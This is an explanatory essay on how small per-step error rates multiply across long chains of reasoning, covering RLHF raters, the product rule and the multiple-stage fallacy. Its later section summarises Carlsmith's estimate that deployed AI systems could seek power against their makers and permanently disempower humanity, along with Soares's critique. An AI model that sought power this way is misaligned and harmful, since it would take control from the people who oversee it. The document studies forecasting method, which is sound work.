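# Underestimating How Per-Step Errors Compound in Long Chains of Reasoning

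## Chains of reasoning and the people who judge them

Much reasoning, including proofs, diagnoses and worked sums, is a chain of steps in which later steps use earlier ones. Even when each step is probably right, a long enough chain can be more likely than not to contain a mistake, and people who underestimate this will trust long chains too much. This has some practical importance now that language models write out their reasoning at length and companies pay people to judge what the models write.

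A school problem gives the idea. A cyclist leaves home at 9:00, rides 60 kilometres to the coast at 20 kilometres an hour, rests there for an hour, and rides back along the same road at 30 kilometres an hour. When does she get home? One worked answer goes like this:

1. The coast is 60 kilometres away, so the ride there and back is 120 kilometres.
2. She rides at 20 kilometres an hour one way and at 30 the other way, so her average speed is 25.
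3. At 25 kilometres an hour, 120 kilometres takes 4.8 hours, which is 4 hours and 48 minutes.
4. With the hour's rest, she is away for 5 hours and 48 minutes.
5. She left at 9:00, so she gets home at 14:48.

Line 2 is wrong because the plain average of 20 and 30 ignores the longer time she spends at the slower speed. The ride out takes three hours and the ride back takes two, so she covers 120 kilometres in five hours, an average of 24, and gets home at 15:00. The line still looks plausible because the two speeds come straight from the problem, averaging them is a familiar step, and the resulting answer is only twelve minutes off.

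Each numbered line is a step. The five lines form a chain because line 3 needs the 25 from line 2, line 4 needs the time from line 3, and so on. A chain that a language model writes for its answer is called a rationale, or chain of thought. The second name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which showed that large models solve more problems if they first write intermediate steps in ordinary language. A chain is sound if every step is correct. The cyclist's chain is not sound, although only one of its five lines introduces a mistake.

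Where one step ends and the next begins is partly a matter of convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked three models to number their steps. Under the paper's rule, a step is wrong if it asserts something untrue about the question as set, the science or mathematics needed to answer it, or what the model wrote in earlier steps. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as an error, and neither does leaving out a proof.

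Rationales have become much longer. The examples that Wei and colleagues gave their models were a few short sentences long. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports statistics on 1,803 correct rationales from one reasoning model, MiniMax-M2, which contain 740,399 steps in total, or about 410 per rationale.

### What raters do

A rater is a person who scores or compares a model's outputs, often to produce training data. The standard method for training on ratings comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings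 to train a second language model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the first model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the first model to favor answers that scored well.

Raters usually compare answers with one another because the absolute values that people assign are inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Suppose a rater sees two answers, y and y′, to a prompt x and prefers y. The reward model gives each answer a number, r(x, y) and r(x, y′), and the usual training rule adjusts the reward model to make

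−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

as small as possible, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two answers get the same reward, this quantity is about 0.69. If the preferred answer is ahead by 3, it is about 0.05. The formula contains the rater's preference and nothing else about the quality of the answers. A rater who prefers a fluent rationale that ends at 14:48 to a clumsy one that ends at 15:00 moves the reward model towards the fluent one, and the reward model then passes that preference on to answers that no person reads.

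People still do this work in large numbers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* describes the task on the same project. The contractor reads a prompt, sums up in one sentence what the user wants, compares four answers, and notes at least three points on which the answers match or miss the behaviour expected of the model. The contractor then scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). Some projects had more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

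### One verdict or many

A contractor who gives an answer 6 out of 7 is rating the answer as a whole. Rating a rationale this way produces a whole-rationale rating, while a step-level rating judges each step separately. Researchers use the related terms outcome supervision, for a training signal that covers a complete chain, and process supervision, for one that covers its individual steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that learning from human preferences typically supplies only a signal about the complete chain. Outcome supervision does not always need a rater, though. In mathematics, a program can often compare the final answer with a key, and Lightman and colleagues usually did this when they wanted one label per solution.

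The researchers had people rate the steps in a model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. In the main phase of the work, raters stopped at the first negative step. Only raters who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 test questions were admitted. The researchers ended up with about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions.

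Other groups gave annotators different tasks. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark only the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. In *ToolComp* (2025), an annotator who marks a step incorrect must also correct it, and the model then continues from the corrected version. In the cyclist's problem, the annotator would change 25 to 24 in line 2, and the model would write a new line 3.

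If nobody repairs line 2, line 3 divides correctly but by a wrong number, and papers differ on how to label such a step. Uesato and colleagues labelled everything from the first major mistake onwards incorrect. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), evaluators split each step into a premise and a conclusion. Line 2 is then a deductive failure, since it draws a wrong conclusion from correct premises, and line 3 is a compounded failure, since a wrong premise leads it to a wrong conclusion. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it, and on that wording line 3 could pass. These differences change how many wrong steps a chain contains but not whether it is sound, because a single wrong step makes it unsound.

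### Every step right, or at least one wrong

A conjunctive event happens only if all of its component events happen. "Every step is correct" is conjunctive, with one component for each step. A disjunctive event, such as "at least one step is wrong", happens if at least one of its component events happens.

For any given chain, exactly one of these two events occurs. The cyclist's chain has five lines, and each is either right or wrong, which makes 32 possible patterns. In one pattern all five lines are right, and in each of the other 31 at least one line is wrong. The patterns are not equally likely, of course, but whatever their probabilities are,

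P(every step is correct) = 1 − P(at least one step is wrong).

This holds whether or not the steps are independent. For example, if twenty steps are independent and each is 95 percent reliable, the chance that all of them are correct is about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one wrong step is about 64 percent.

The two descriptions are equivalent, but they take different amounts of work to establish. One wrong step makes a chain unsound, so a reader who finds one can stop there, while certifying the chain requires reading all of it. Lightman and colleagues similarly observe that when a solution has no easily checked final answer, a rater deciding whether it is correct is in effect looking for its first mistake. A conscientious rating of the whole rationale would then take about the same reading as a step-level one. But a rater can submit a single score without doing that reading, whereas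 a step-level form at least requires a mark against each line until the first mistake.

### Three questions a rater may be answering

The question "Is this rationale good?" can mean at least three things: whether every step is correct, whether the conclusion follows from the lines above it, or whether the final answer is true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument always has a true conclusion. An unsound argument may also have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false.

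In the cyclist's chain, line 2 and the answer are wrong, but the conclusion follows from the lines above it, since an average speed of 25 does give 14:48. Suppose the problem had asked whether she will be home in time for a telephone call at 16:00. The solution would need only a sixth line: "14:48 is before 16:00, so yes." The answer would then be true and follow from the lines above it, even though line 2 is still wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* also has a category for the sixth line, "fortuitous correctness", in which a flawed premise happens to yield a correct conclusion. The encyclopedia also gives an example in which the conclusion does not follow: all popes reside at the Vatican, and John Paul II resides at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. It presents the premises and the conclusion as true, but the same form of argument would lead to the conclusion that every resident of the Vatican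 is a pope.

The questions are therefore not interchangeable. If every step is correct, including the last inference, then the conclusion follows from the lines above it and the answer is true. But a chain can contain a wrong step even if its answer is true or its conclusion follows from the lines above it.

Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions and labelled the final answer and the first wrong step separately. In 130 solutions the answer was correct and they found no error. In 83 the answer was wrong. The remaining 24 reached the correct answer but contained an error, which is about one in six of all the correct answers. Most of those errors did little damage. Eight were in exploratory passages or the model corrected them, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the result. The argument for the answer itself failed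 in only two solutions. In one of these, the model treated two energy levels as identical when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the question asked only how many levels lie below 14, so the count was still correct.

On easier problems, the share of correct answers reached through a wrong step depends heavily on the model's training. Uesato and colleagues studied grade-school word problems and found that, across ten of their models, between 3.4 and 19.8 percent of solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step. Their raters disagreed enough to make the individual figures noisy. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from an earlier model and found that it had reached two of them by coincidence.

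People also agree more on some of the questions than on others. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators each judged the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86 percent of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on which step was the first wrong one.

The question a rater answers depends partly on what information the rater is given. Lightman and colleagues gave their raters the correct final answer but no worked solution, while Uesato and colleagues supplied a full reference solution. A rater with neither can judge the final answer only by working the problem or trusting the rationale. If such a rater gives the cyclist's rationale 6 out of 7, the score alone does not show whether the rater checked every line, found the argument coherent, or thought the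 arrival time sounded about right.

### The inference in three claims

The worry about raters and long rationales is an inference, and it has three parts:

1. Long chains often contain an error even when each step, taken alone, is good.
2. People do not sense how often this happens, an idea that draws on experiments in which they overestimated the chance of joint success.
3. Raters who judge rationales as wholes therefore accept too many flawed ones.

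The claims call for different evidence. Claim 1 is about chains, so it depends on arithmetic and on the mistakes that models make. Claim 2 is about how people judge probabilities. Claim 3 is about what raters do when asked for a score or a preference rather than a probability. In claim 3, accepting a flawed rationale means judging an unsound chain favourably, whether or not its final answer is true. "Too many" needs a standard of comparison, and a natural one is the number that the same raters would accept if they had to judge every step separately.

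## How small error rates multiply along a chain

Claim 1 is about how often long chains contain an error. This depends on how reliable the steps are, how many there are, and whether mistakes tend to cluster in the same chains.

### The product rule

The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Now let C₁ stand for "step 1 is correct", C₂ for "step 2 is correct", and so on. Steps 1 and 2 are both correct with probability P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁). To bring in step 3, take "steps 1 and 2 are correct" as A and "step 3 is correct" as B, which adds the factor P(C₃ | C₁ and C₂). Every further step adds a factor of the same kind. If pᵢ is the probability that step i is correct given that all the steps before it are correct, then for n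 steps

P(every step is correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

This is the product rule, where pᵢ is the reliability of step i. Suppose a model writes 10,000 chains and each step is 95 percent reliable. Each step then removes 5 percent of the chains that are still sound, leaving 9,500 after one step, 9,025 after two, and about 8,574 after three. Once a chain contains a mistake, it no longer counts as sound, whatever its later steps contain.

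If every step has the same reliability p, the product is simply pⁿ. For twenty steps at 95 percent, repeated squaring gets there quickly:

- 0.95² = 0.9025
- 0.95⁴ = 0.9025² ≈ 0.8145
- 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.8145² ≈ 0.6634
- 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.6634² ≈ 0.4401
- 0.95²⁰ = 0.95¹⁶ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.4401 × 0.8145 ≈ 0.358

The table gives the probability that a chain is sound for some other values.

| Per-step reliability | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
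|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.122 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.358 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.366 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.905 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 95 to 99 percent looks like a modest improvement over five steps, but over a hundred steps it raises the share of sound chains from about one in 170 to more than one in three.

Early writers on probability worked this out for testimony. An essay of 1699 in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, which scholars now attribute to the bishop George Hooper, considers a report passed along a chain of people who are each five-sixths reliable. If a first-hand report of £1,200 is worth £1,000, the same report at second hand is worth five-sixths of that, or about £833. By the fourth reporter it is worth less than half of the £1,200. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation,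 1902), used twenty witnesses who are each nine-tenths reliable and found that the probability falls below one-eighth, which agrees with the 0.122 in the table. He compared the effect to looking through panes of glass, where a fairly small number is enough to hide an object that is clearly visible through one.

Laplace exempted pure mathematics because, he argued, its most distant consequences are as certain as the principles they come from. This is true of valid inferences, which always lead from true premises to true conclusions, but a reasoner can still make mistakes in carrying them out. The worked answer to the cyclist's problem went wrong at line 2, even though the problem is pure arithmetic.

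### How long a chain can be

The same formula can be run backwards. If a chain of n equally reliable steps is to be sound with probability s, then pⁿ = s, and so

p = s^(1/n) and n = ln s / ln p,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90 percent chance over twenty steps, each step needs a reliability of 0.9^(1/20), which is about 0.995. The error rate per step has to fall from 5 percent to about half a percent. Over a hundred steps the same target allows only about one error in a thousand steps. Going the other way, a model with 95 percent reliability per step can write only two steps before the chance of a sound chain drops below 90 percent.

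Setting s to one half gives the length at which soundness becomes a coin toss:

half-length = ln 2 / (−ln p).

If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a chain has a 50 percent chance of being sound at a length of (ln 2)/(−ln p) steps. This half-length is about 13.5 steps when p is 95 percent, so a 13-step chain is slightly more likely than not to be sound and a 14-step chain is slightly less likely than not. The half-length is about 6.6 steps at 90 percent, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. When errors are rare, −ln p is close to the error rate, so the half-length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles it.

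Doubling the half-length from 13.5 steps to 27 takes a gain of about 2.5 percentage points in per-step reliability, and doubling it again to 54 takes only about 1.3 points more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that shrinking gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a language model can complete. They offer their derivation as an illustration. It assumes that steps are independent, that a model never recovers from a mistake and that accuracy is the same at every step, though accuracy did not stay constant in their own experiments.

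*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. It measures a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it. Doubling the length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Likewise, extending the twenty-step chain to forty steps lowers its chance of being sound from 0.358 to 0.358², or about 13 percent.

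A chain of twenty steps with a 5 percent error rate per step contains n(1 − p) = 20 × 0.05 = 1 error on average. If the steps are independent, about 36 percent of such chains have no error, 38 percent have exactly one, 19 percent have two, and the remaining 8 percent or so have three or more. About 64 percent therefore have at least one error, and the chains with several bring the average up to one.

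A hundred steps at 99 percent also contain one error on average, and 37 percent of those chains are sound. If the number of steps grows while the average stays at one error per chain, the share of sound chains approaches 1/e, or about 36.8 percent. Adding up the error rates gives a good estimate of the chance of at least one error only while the total is small. For five steps at 99 percent, the sum is 5 percent and the exact chance is 4.9 percent. For twenty steps at 95 percent, the sum is 100 percent, but the exact chance is about 64 percent.

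### Where independence comes in

The product rule does not require the steps to be independent. Each factor is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, so it already accounts for their influence. If that probability is 0.95 for each of twenty steps, the chance that the whole chain is correct is 0.358, however closely the steps are connected.

Independence matters when someone multiplies unconditional reliabilities instead. The unconditional reliability of step 7 is the share of all chains in which step 7 is correct, including chains that went wrong at step 3. It equals the conditional reliability if the steps are independent. Otherwise, the product of the unconditional reliabilities can be higher or lower than the chain's actual reliability.

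In an example from Laplace, two of three urns contain only white balls and the third contains only black ones, but nobody knows which is which. The chance of drawing a white ball from urn C is 2/3. If that ball is white, the black balls must be in A or B, so the chance of drawing a white ball from B is then 1/2. The probability of drawing white balls from both C and B is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Multiplying the chances for each urn considered alone would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is too high.

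Published accuracy figures may not be conditional on the earlier steps being correct, so it is easy to use the wrong kind of number by accident. Sinha and colleagues, for instance, define step accuracy as how often a model moves correctly from one state to the next, whether or not the starting state was right. By that definition, line 3 of the cyclist's answer counts as correct despite the error in line 2. Such a figure averages over chains that are still correct and chains that already contain an error. If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, the average will be lower than the step accuracy in chains with no errors so far.

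Suppose, then, that a researcher knows only the unconditional figures, and that each of twenty steps is correct in 95 percent of chains. The chance that all twenty are correct cannot be more than 0.95, because every sound chain is among the 95 percent that get step 1 right. The chance of at least one error, for its part, cannot be more than the sum of the error rates, because that sum counts every unsound chain at least once. If qᵢ is the unconditional reliability of step i, then

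1 − [(1 − q₁) + … + (1 − qₙ)] ≤ P(every step is correct) ≤ the smallest qᵢ.

If the left side is negative, the lower bound is zero. The error rates for the twenty steps add to 1, so the chance that the whole chain is sound can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

With a 5% error rate at each of 20 steps, the share of sound chains can be as high as 95% or as low as zero, depending on how the errors overlap. If the same five chains out of a hundred go wrong at every step, the other 95 are sound. If five new chains go wrong at each step, then by step 20 every chain has exactly one error and none is sound. The product of conditional reliabilities gives the correct result in both cases. In the first, it is 0.95 followed by nineteen factors of 1. In the second, it is 95/100 × 90/95 × 85/90 and so on down to 0/5, which is zero.

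Adams and Levine state the lower limit as a theorem about deductive arguments. They define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. They mention the lottery paradox as a case in which the number of premises is essential. In a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket will lose is 95 percent probable. Together, the twenty such statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. A set of reasoning problems would work the same way if each contained one step, in an unpredictable place, that the model always got wrong.

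Without assuming that errors are independent, the limits on the share of sound chains are too wide to be useful for twenty steps at 95 percent accuracy, but they narrow as errors become rarer. If each of the twenty steps is correct in 99.5 percent of chains, the error rates add up to 10 percent, so at least 90 percent of chains are sound.

### Easy problems and hard problems

In practice, one likely source of dependence is that some problems are harder than others. Suppose half the problems in a set are easy, with a reliability of 0.99 at each step, and half are hard, with 0.91. Steps are independent within each problem, and every problem takes twenty steps. Averaged over the whole set, each step is correct 95 percent of the time, as before. But the share of sound chains is now

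½ × 0.99²⁰ + ½ × 0.91²⁰ ≈ ½ × 0.818 + ½ × 0.152 ≈ 0.485.

So 48 percent of chains are sound, compared with 36 percent when all problems are equally difficult. The average number of errors per chain is still exactly one. Chains for easy problems average 0.2 errors and chains for hard ones average 1.8, so the errors are concentrated in fewer chains.

The product rule still holds here, but its factors are no longer all 0.95. One correct step is weak evidence that the problem is easy, and nineteen are fairly strong evidence. Among chains that are correct through step 19, only about 17 percent belong to hard problems. The chance that the next step is correct, given that all earlier steps are, therefore rises from 0.95 at step 1 to about 0.977 at step 20, even though the model becomes no more reliable on any single problem.

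The effect increases with chain length. After a hundred steps, almost every hard chain has failed, but 37 percent of the easy ones are still sound, so about 18 percent of all chains are sound. Assuming a uniform per-step accuracy of 0.95 gives 0.6 percent, which is too low by a factor of about thirty.

It matters, though, that the variation is between problems. If instead every chain had ten steps at 0.99 and ten at 0.91, the average would still be 0.95, but the probability of a sound chain would be 0.99¹⁰ × 0.91¹⁰, or about 35 percent, slightly lower than with twenty equal steps. The same average reliability of 95 percent can therefore give quite different shares of sound chains, depending on where the weak steps are.

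Differences in difficulty between tasks make it harder to infer an error rate from a curve of success against task length. Ord's half-life model was based on data from METR, a research organisation that compares how often AI agents complete tasks with how long those tasks take people. A constant failure rate fitted the data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Ord warned in a footnote that if tasks differ in difficulty, the combined curve falls more slowly than any constant-rate curve, which makes the failure rate appear to decline. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found a declining rate for every model.

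That conclusion may go too far, because the tasks mix easy and hard problems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a declining curve of the type Hamilton fitted can come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, as long as the rates differ between tasks. It can even come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the work goes on. No amount of data on success rates at different lengths can distinguish these cases.

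Repeating the same tasks can show whether some are harder than others. In the mixture above, suppose the model attempts each problem twice and the two attempts are independent. Both chains are sound on 67 percent of the easy problems and 2 percent of the hard ones, or about 35 percent overall. If every problem had the same 48 percent chance, both would be sound about 23.5 percent of the time, so the higher figure shows that the problems differ. Repetition can also test whether reliability changes along the chain. If reliability is constant within each problem, two sound chains of twenty steps are exactly as probable as one sound chain of forty, because 0.99²⁰ × 0.99²⁰ = 0.99⁴⁰, and the same holds for 0.91. If errors became rarer as a chain went on, one sound chain of forty steps would be more probable than two of twenty. Zhao's version of this test requires the same mix of easy and hard tasks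 at every length, and it can mislead if the attempts share some other cause of failure.

### What counts as one step

A per-step reliability means little without a stated step size. A chain of twenty steps at 0.95 can also be described as ten pairs at 0.9025, four blocks of five steps at about 0.774 (0.95⁵), or forty half-steps at about 0.975. Each description gives the same probability, about 0.358, that the whole chain is sound.

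Two people who divide the same rationales differently may therefore report reliabilities of 95 and 77 percent even if they agree on everything else. But an estimate that combines the reliability from one description with the number of steps from the other will be wrong. Four steps at 0.95 would give 81 percent, and forty steps at 0.95 would give 13 percent. The long MiniMax-M2 rationales mentioned earlier average about 410 steps, so they would need about 99.8 percent reliability per step to have an even chance of being sound. Grouped into 41 passages of ten steps, the same rationales would need only about 98.3 percent per passage. Neither figure was measured on the model, but the difference shows why 98 percent could be good for one way of dividing the text and poor for another.

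Some quantities depend on how the chain is divided. The twenty steps contain one wrong step on average, but the four blocks contain about 0.9 wrong blocks, because two errors in the same block count once. If each block is correct in 77.4 percent of chains, then even without assuming independence, between about 10 and 77 percent of chains must be sound. The range for twenty separate steps is wider, from 0 to 95 percent. The block figures are more informative because they reflect any dependence among the steps inside each block.

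Ord measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, which avoids counting steps. If the failure rate per minute is constant, an hour-long task has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one task, six ten-minute tasks, or one twenty-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

Asking a model to work in larger or smaller pieces, unlike describing its finished work that way, can change what it writes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and varied how many numbers they received per turn but not how many they received overall. One model, Qwen3 32B, seemed to do worse with many small turns. Another, Gemma3 12B, did best with very small or very large turns and badly in between.

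## When multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer

The product pⁿ is the probability that every step in a chain is correct. Often, though, people want to know how likely the conclusion is to be true. Using pⁿ for that assumes that the conclusion is false if any step is wrong, and that the per-step reliability estimates are accurate.

### Other ways for a conclusion to be true

A chain with a wrong step can still end in the right place, as when the cyclist's faulty arrival time gives the correct answer to whether she will be home by 16:00. Since a sound chain always has a true conclusion,

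P(conclusion is true) = P(chain is sound) + P(chain is unsound) × P(conclusion is true | chain is unsound).

The first term is pⁿ, and the rest cannot be negative, so the probability is at least pⁿ. How much the rest adds depends on the question. If each step is correct with probability 0.95, a chain of twenty steps is sound with probability 0.358. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and unsound chains get it right half the time, the conclusion is true with probability 0.358 + 0.642 × 0.5, or about 0.68. If the answer is a time of day, few unsound chains will give the right minute, so the probability is close to 0.358. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 22 percent of the unsound chains had the correct final answer.

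Someone defending the product can fairly reply that a failed argument gives no support to its conclusion, even if the conclusion happens to be true. If twenty steps are the only reason to believe a surprising conclusion, its probability is little higher than 0.358, the probability that every step is correct.

Suppose a conclusion has two arguments behind it, each with ten steps, and every step is 95 percent reliable. Each argument is sound with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. If their errors are independent, both are unsound with probability (1 − 0.599)², or about 0.161, so at least one is sound with probability 0.839. The same twenty steps in a single chain would give 0.358, because all twenty would have to be correct, whereas with two arguments either complete set of ten is enough.

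Arguments are often less independent than they look. If the two share their first five steps, the chance that at least one is sound falls to 0.774 × (1 − 0.226²), or about 0.734. Two people who misread a problem in the same way can produce quite different solutions, but the second solution doesn't make it any more likely that one of them is right.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described "six stages of doom" that he expected Donald Trump to face in the Republican primaries. Later that year he put Trump's chance of the nomination well below 20 percent. By the following May he expected Trump to win and admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported.

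Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this forecast to illustrate what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes the central passage. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. Each stage's probability should be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened, and even people who know this find it hard to adjust their beliefs enough for a world they are only imagining.

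A made-up candidate shows how much this can matter. He must win six contests. There is a 20 percent chance that he is a strong campaigner, who wins each contest with probability 0.95, and an 80 percent chance that he is a weak one, who wins each with probability 0.4. Before the voting starts, his chance in any given contest is 51 percent, and 0.51⁶ is about 1.8 percent. His actual chance of winning all six is

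0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.15.

A candidate who has won five contests is almost certainly strong, so his chance of winning the sixth is about 92 percent. A forecaster who still says 51 percent has not accounted for the five wins. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of easy and hard problems.

Yudkowsky also points out that people leave out alternatives. There may be several ways to reach a stage, so some of the listed events do not need to happen. And people prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. If a claim that is 90 percent likely is split into twenty stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 99.5 percent. Someone who gives each stage 95 percent because it seems more modest will end up at 36 percent for the whole claim. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low number has a motive to list more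 stages.

None of these is a mistake in the multiplication, and Kaufman thinks the method is good. He had a personal interest, since Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". (Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them.) Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong. He thought it unlikely that running a revived person as a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap computers. He had also looked for other routes, and put physical revival at under 0.1 percent. He conceded a fault in his first version, where the "other reasons" for failure had added up to 75 percent.

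Kaufman's best evidence for the method is its common use for conversion funnels, where people estimate the share of visitors who will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. It should work well there, because a business can measure each conditional rate by counting how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next. A forecaster of a one-off event has no such counts and has to imagine the rates.

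In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied a series of probabilities, each of which they had to estimate by imagining that the earlier steps had happened, and got 0.4 percent. They say that getting above 10 percent would take probabilities that feel unreasonably high. That feeling is weak evidence if Yudkowsky is right that people tend to give each step a middling probability, since conditional probabilities late in a list often ought to be high.

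### A dispute over six premises

The most detailed exchange about the fallacy concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best people at some important tasks, make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He split the possibility of a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

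| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
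| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith knew of the objection and listed much the same biases. He called his 5 percent a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

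Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up with a probability around 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That works out to about 1.5 percent for six stages and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-stage format.

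Soares then tried the format on himself. For a three-premise version of the argument he had given 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. For the six-premise version he quickly wrote down 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100, which multiply to 69 percent. He took the gap as a sign that he too had failed to condition enough.

In a reply alongside the comments, Carlsmith argued that some claims really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, he would split the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. He thought the skill was in choosing the right places to split an argument. If one hidden factor affects several stages, such as Trump being a very good campaigner, he would make it a separate premise. He also doubted that scenarios outside his premises accounted for close to half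 of the total risk.

Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others are not, but he thought Carlsmith had broken the wrong outcome into steps. In Carlsmith's report, humanity survives if any one of six things goes right. One could just as well say that survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Soares gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which were not his own estimates but the sort a cautious person might choose. Multiplied together, they put survival at only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. That is true, and his own product was a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe for the same reason. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 22.5 percent chance of survival leave more than 70 percent unaccounted for.

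Carlsmith's 5 percent is close to what a row of coin tosses would give, which is a reason for suspicion but does not show that the number is wrong. He gave reasons for each premise, and his probabilities range from 40 to 95 percent. He also wrote a three-premise version that came to about 5 percent, but this is less reassuring than it seems because he deliberately tried to make the versions agree. It would be more informative to give the short version to one group of people and the long version to another.

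In a more recent example, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6 percent chance of extinction from misaligned AI. He defended the estimate by saying that he had conditioned on the earlier stages, and that people also go wrong by failing to multiply at all. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying you have conditioned doesn't guarantee that you did it well. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone gives each year a 99 percent chance of survival because nobody knows much about, say, 2093. Multiplying these gives a 63 percent chance that humanity dies out. The method can therefore produce alarming estimates as easily as reassuring ones, depending on whether someone divides survival or extinction into stages.

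### Hume's vanishing confidence

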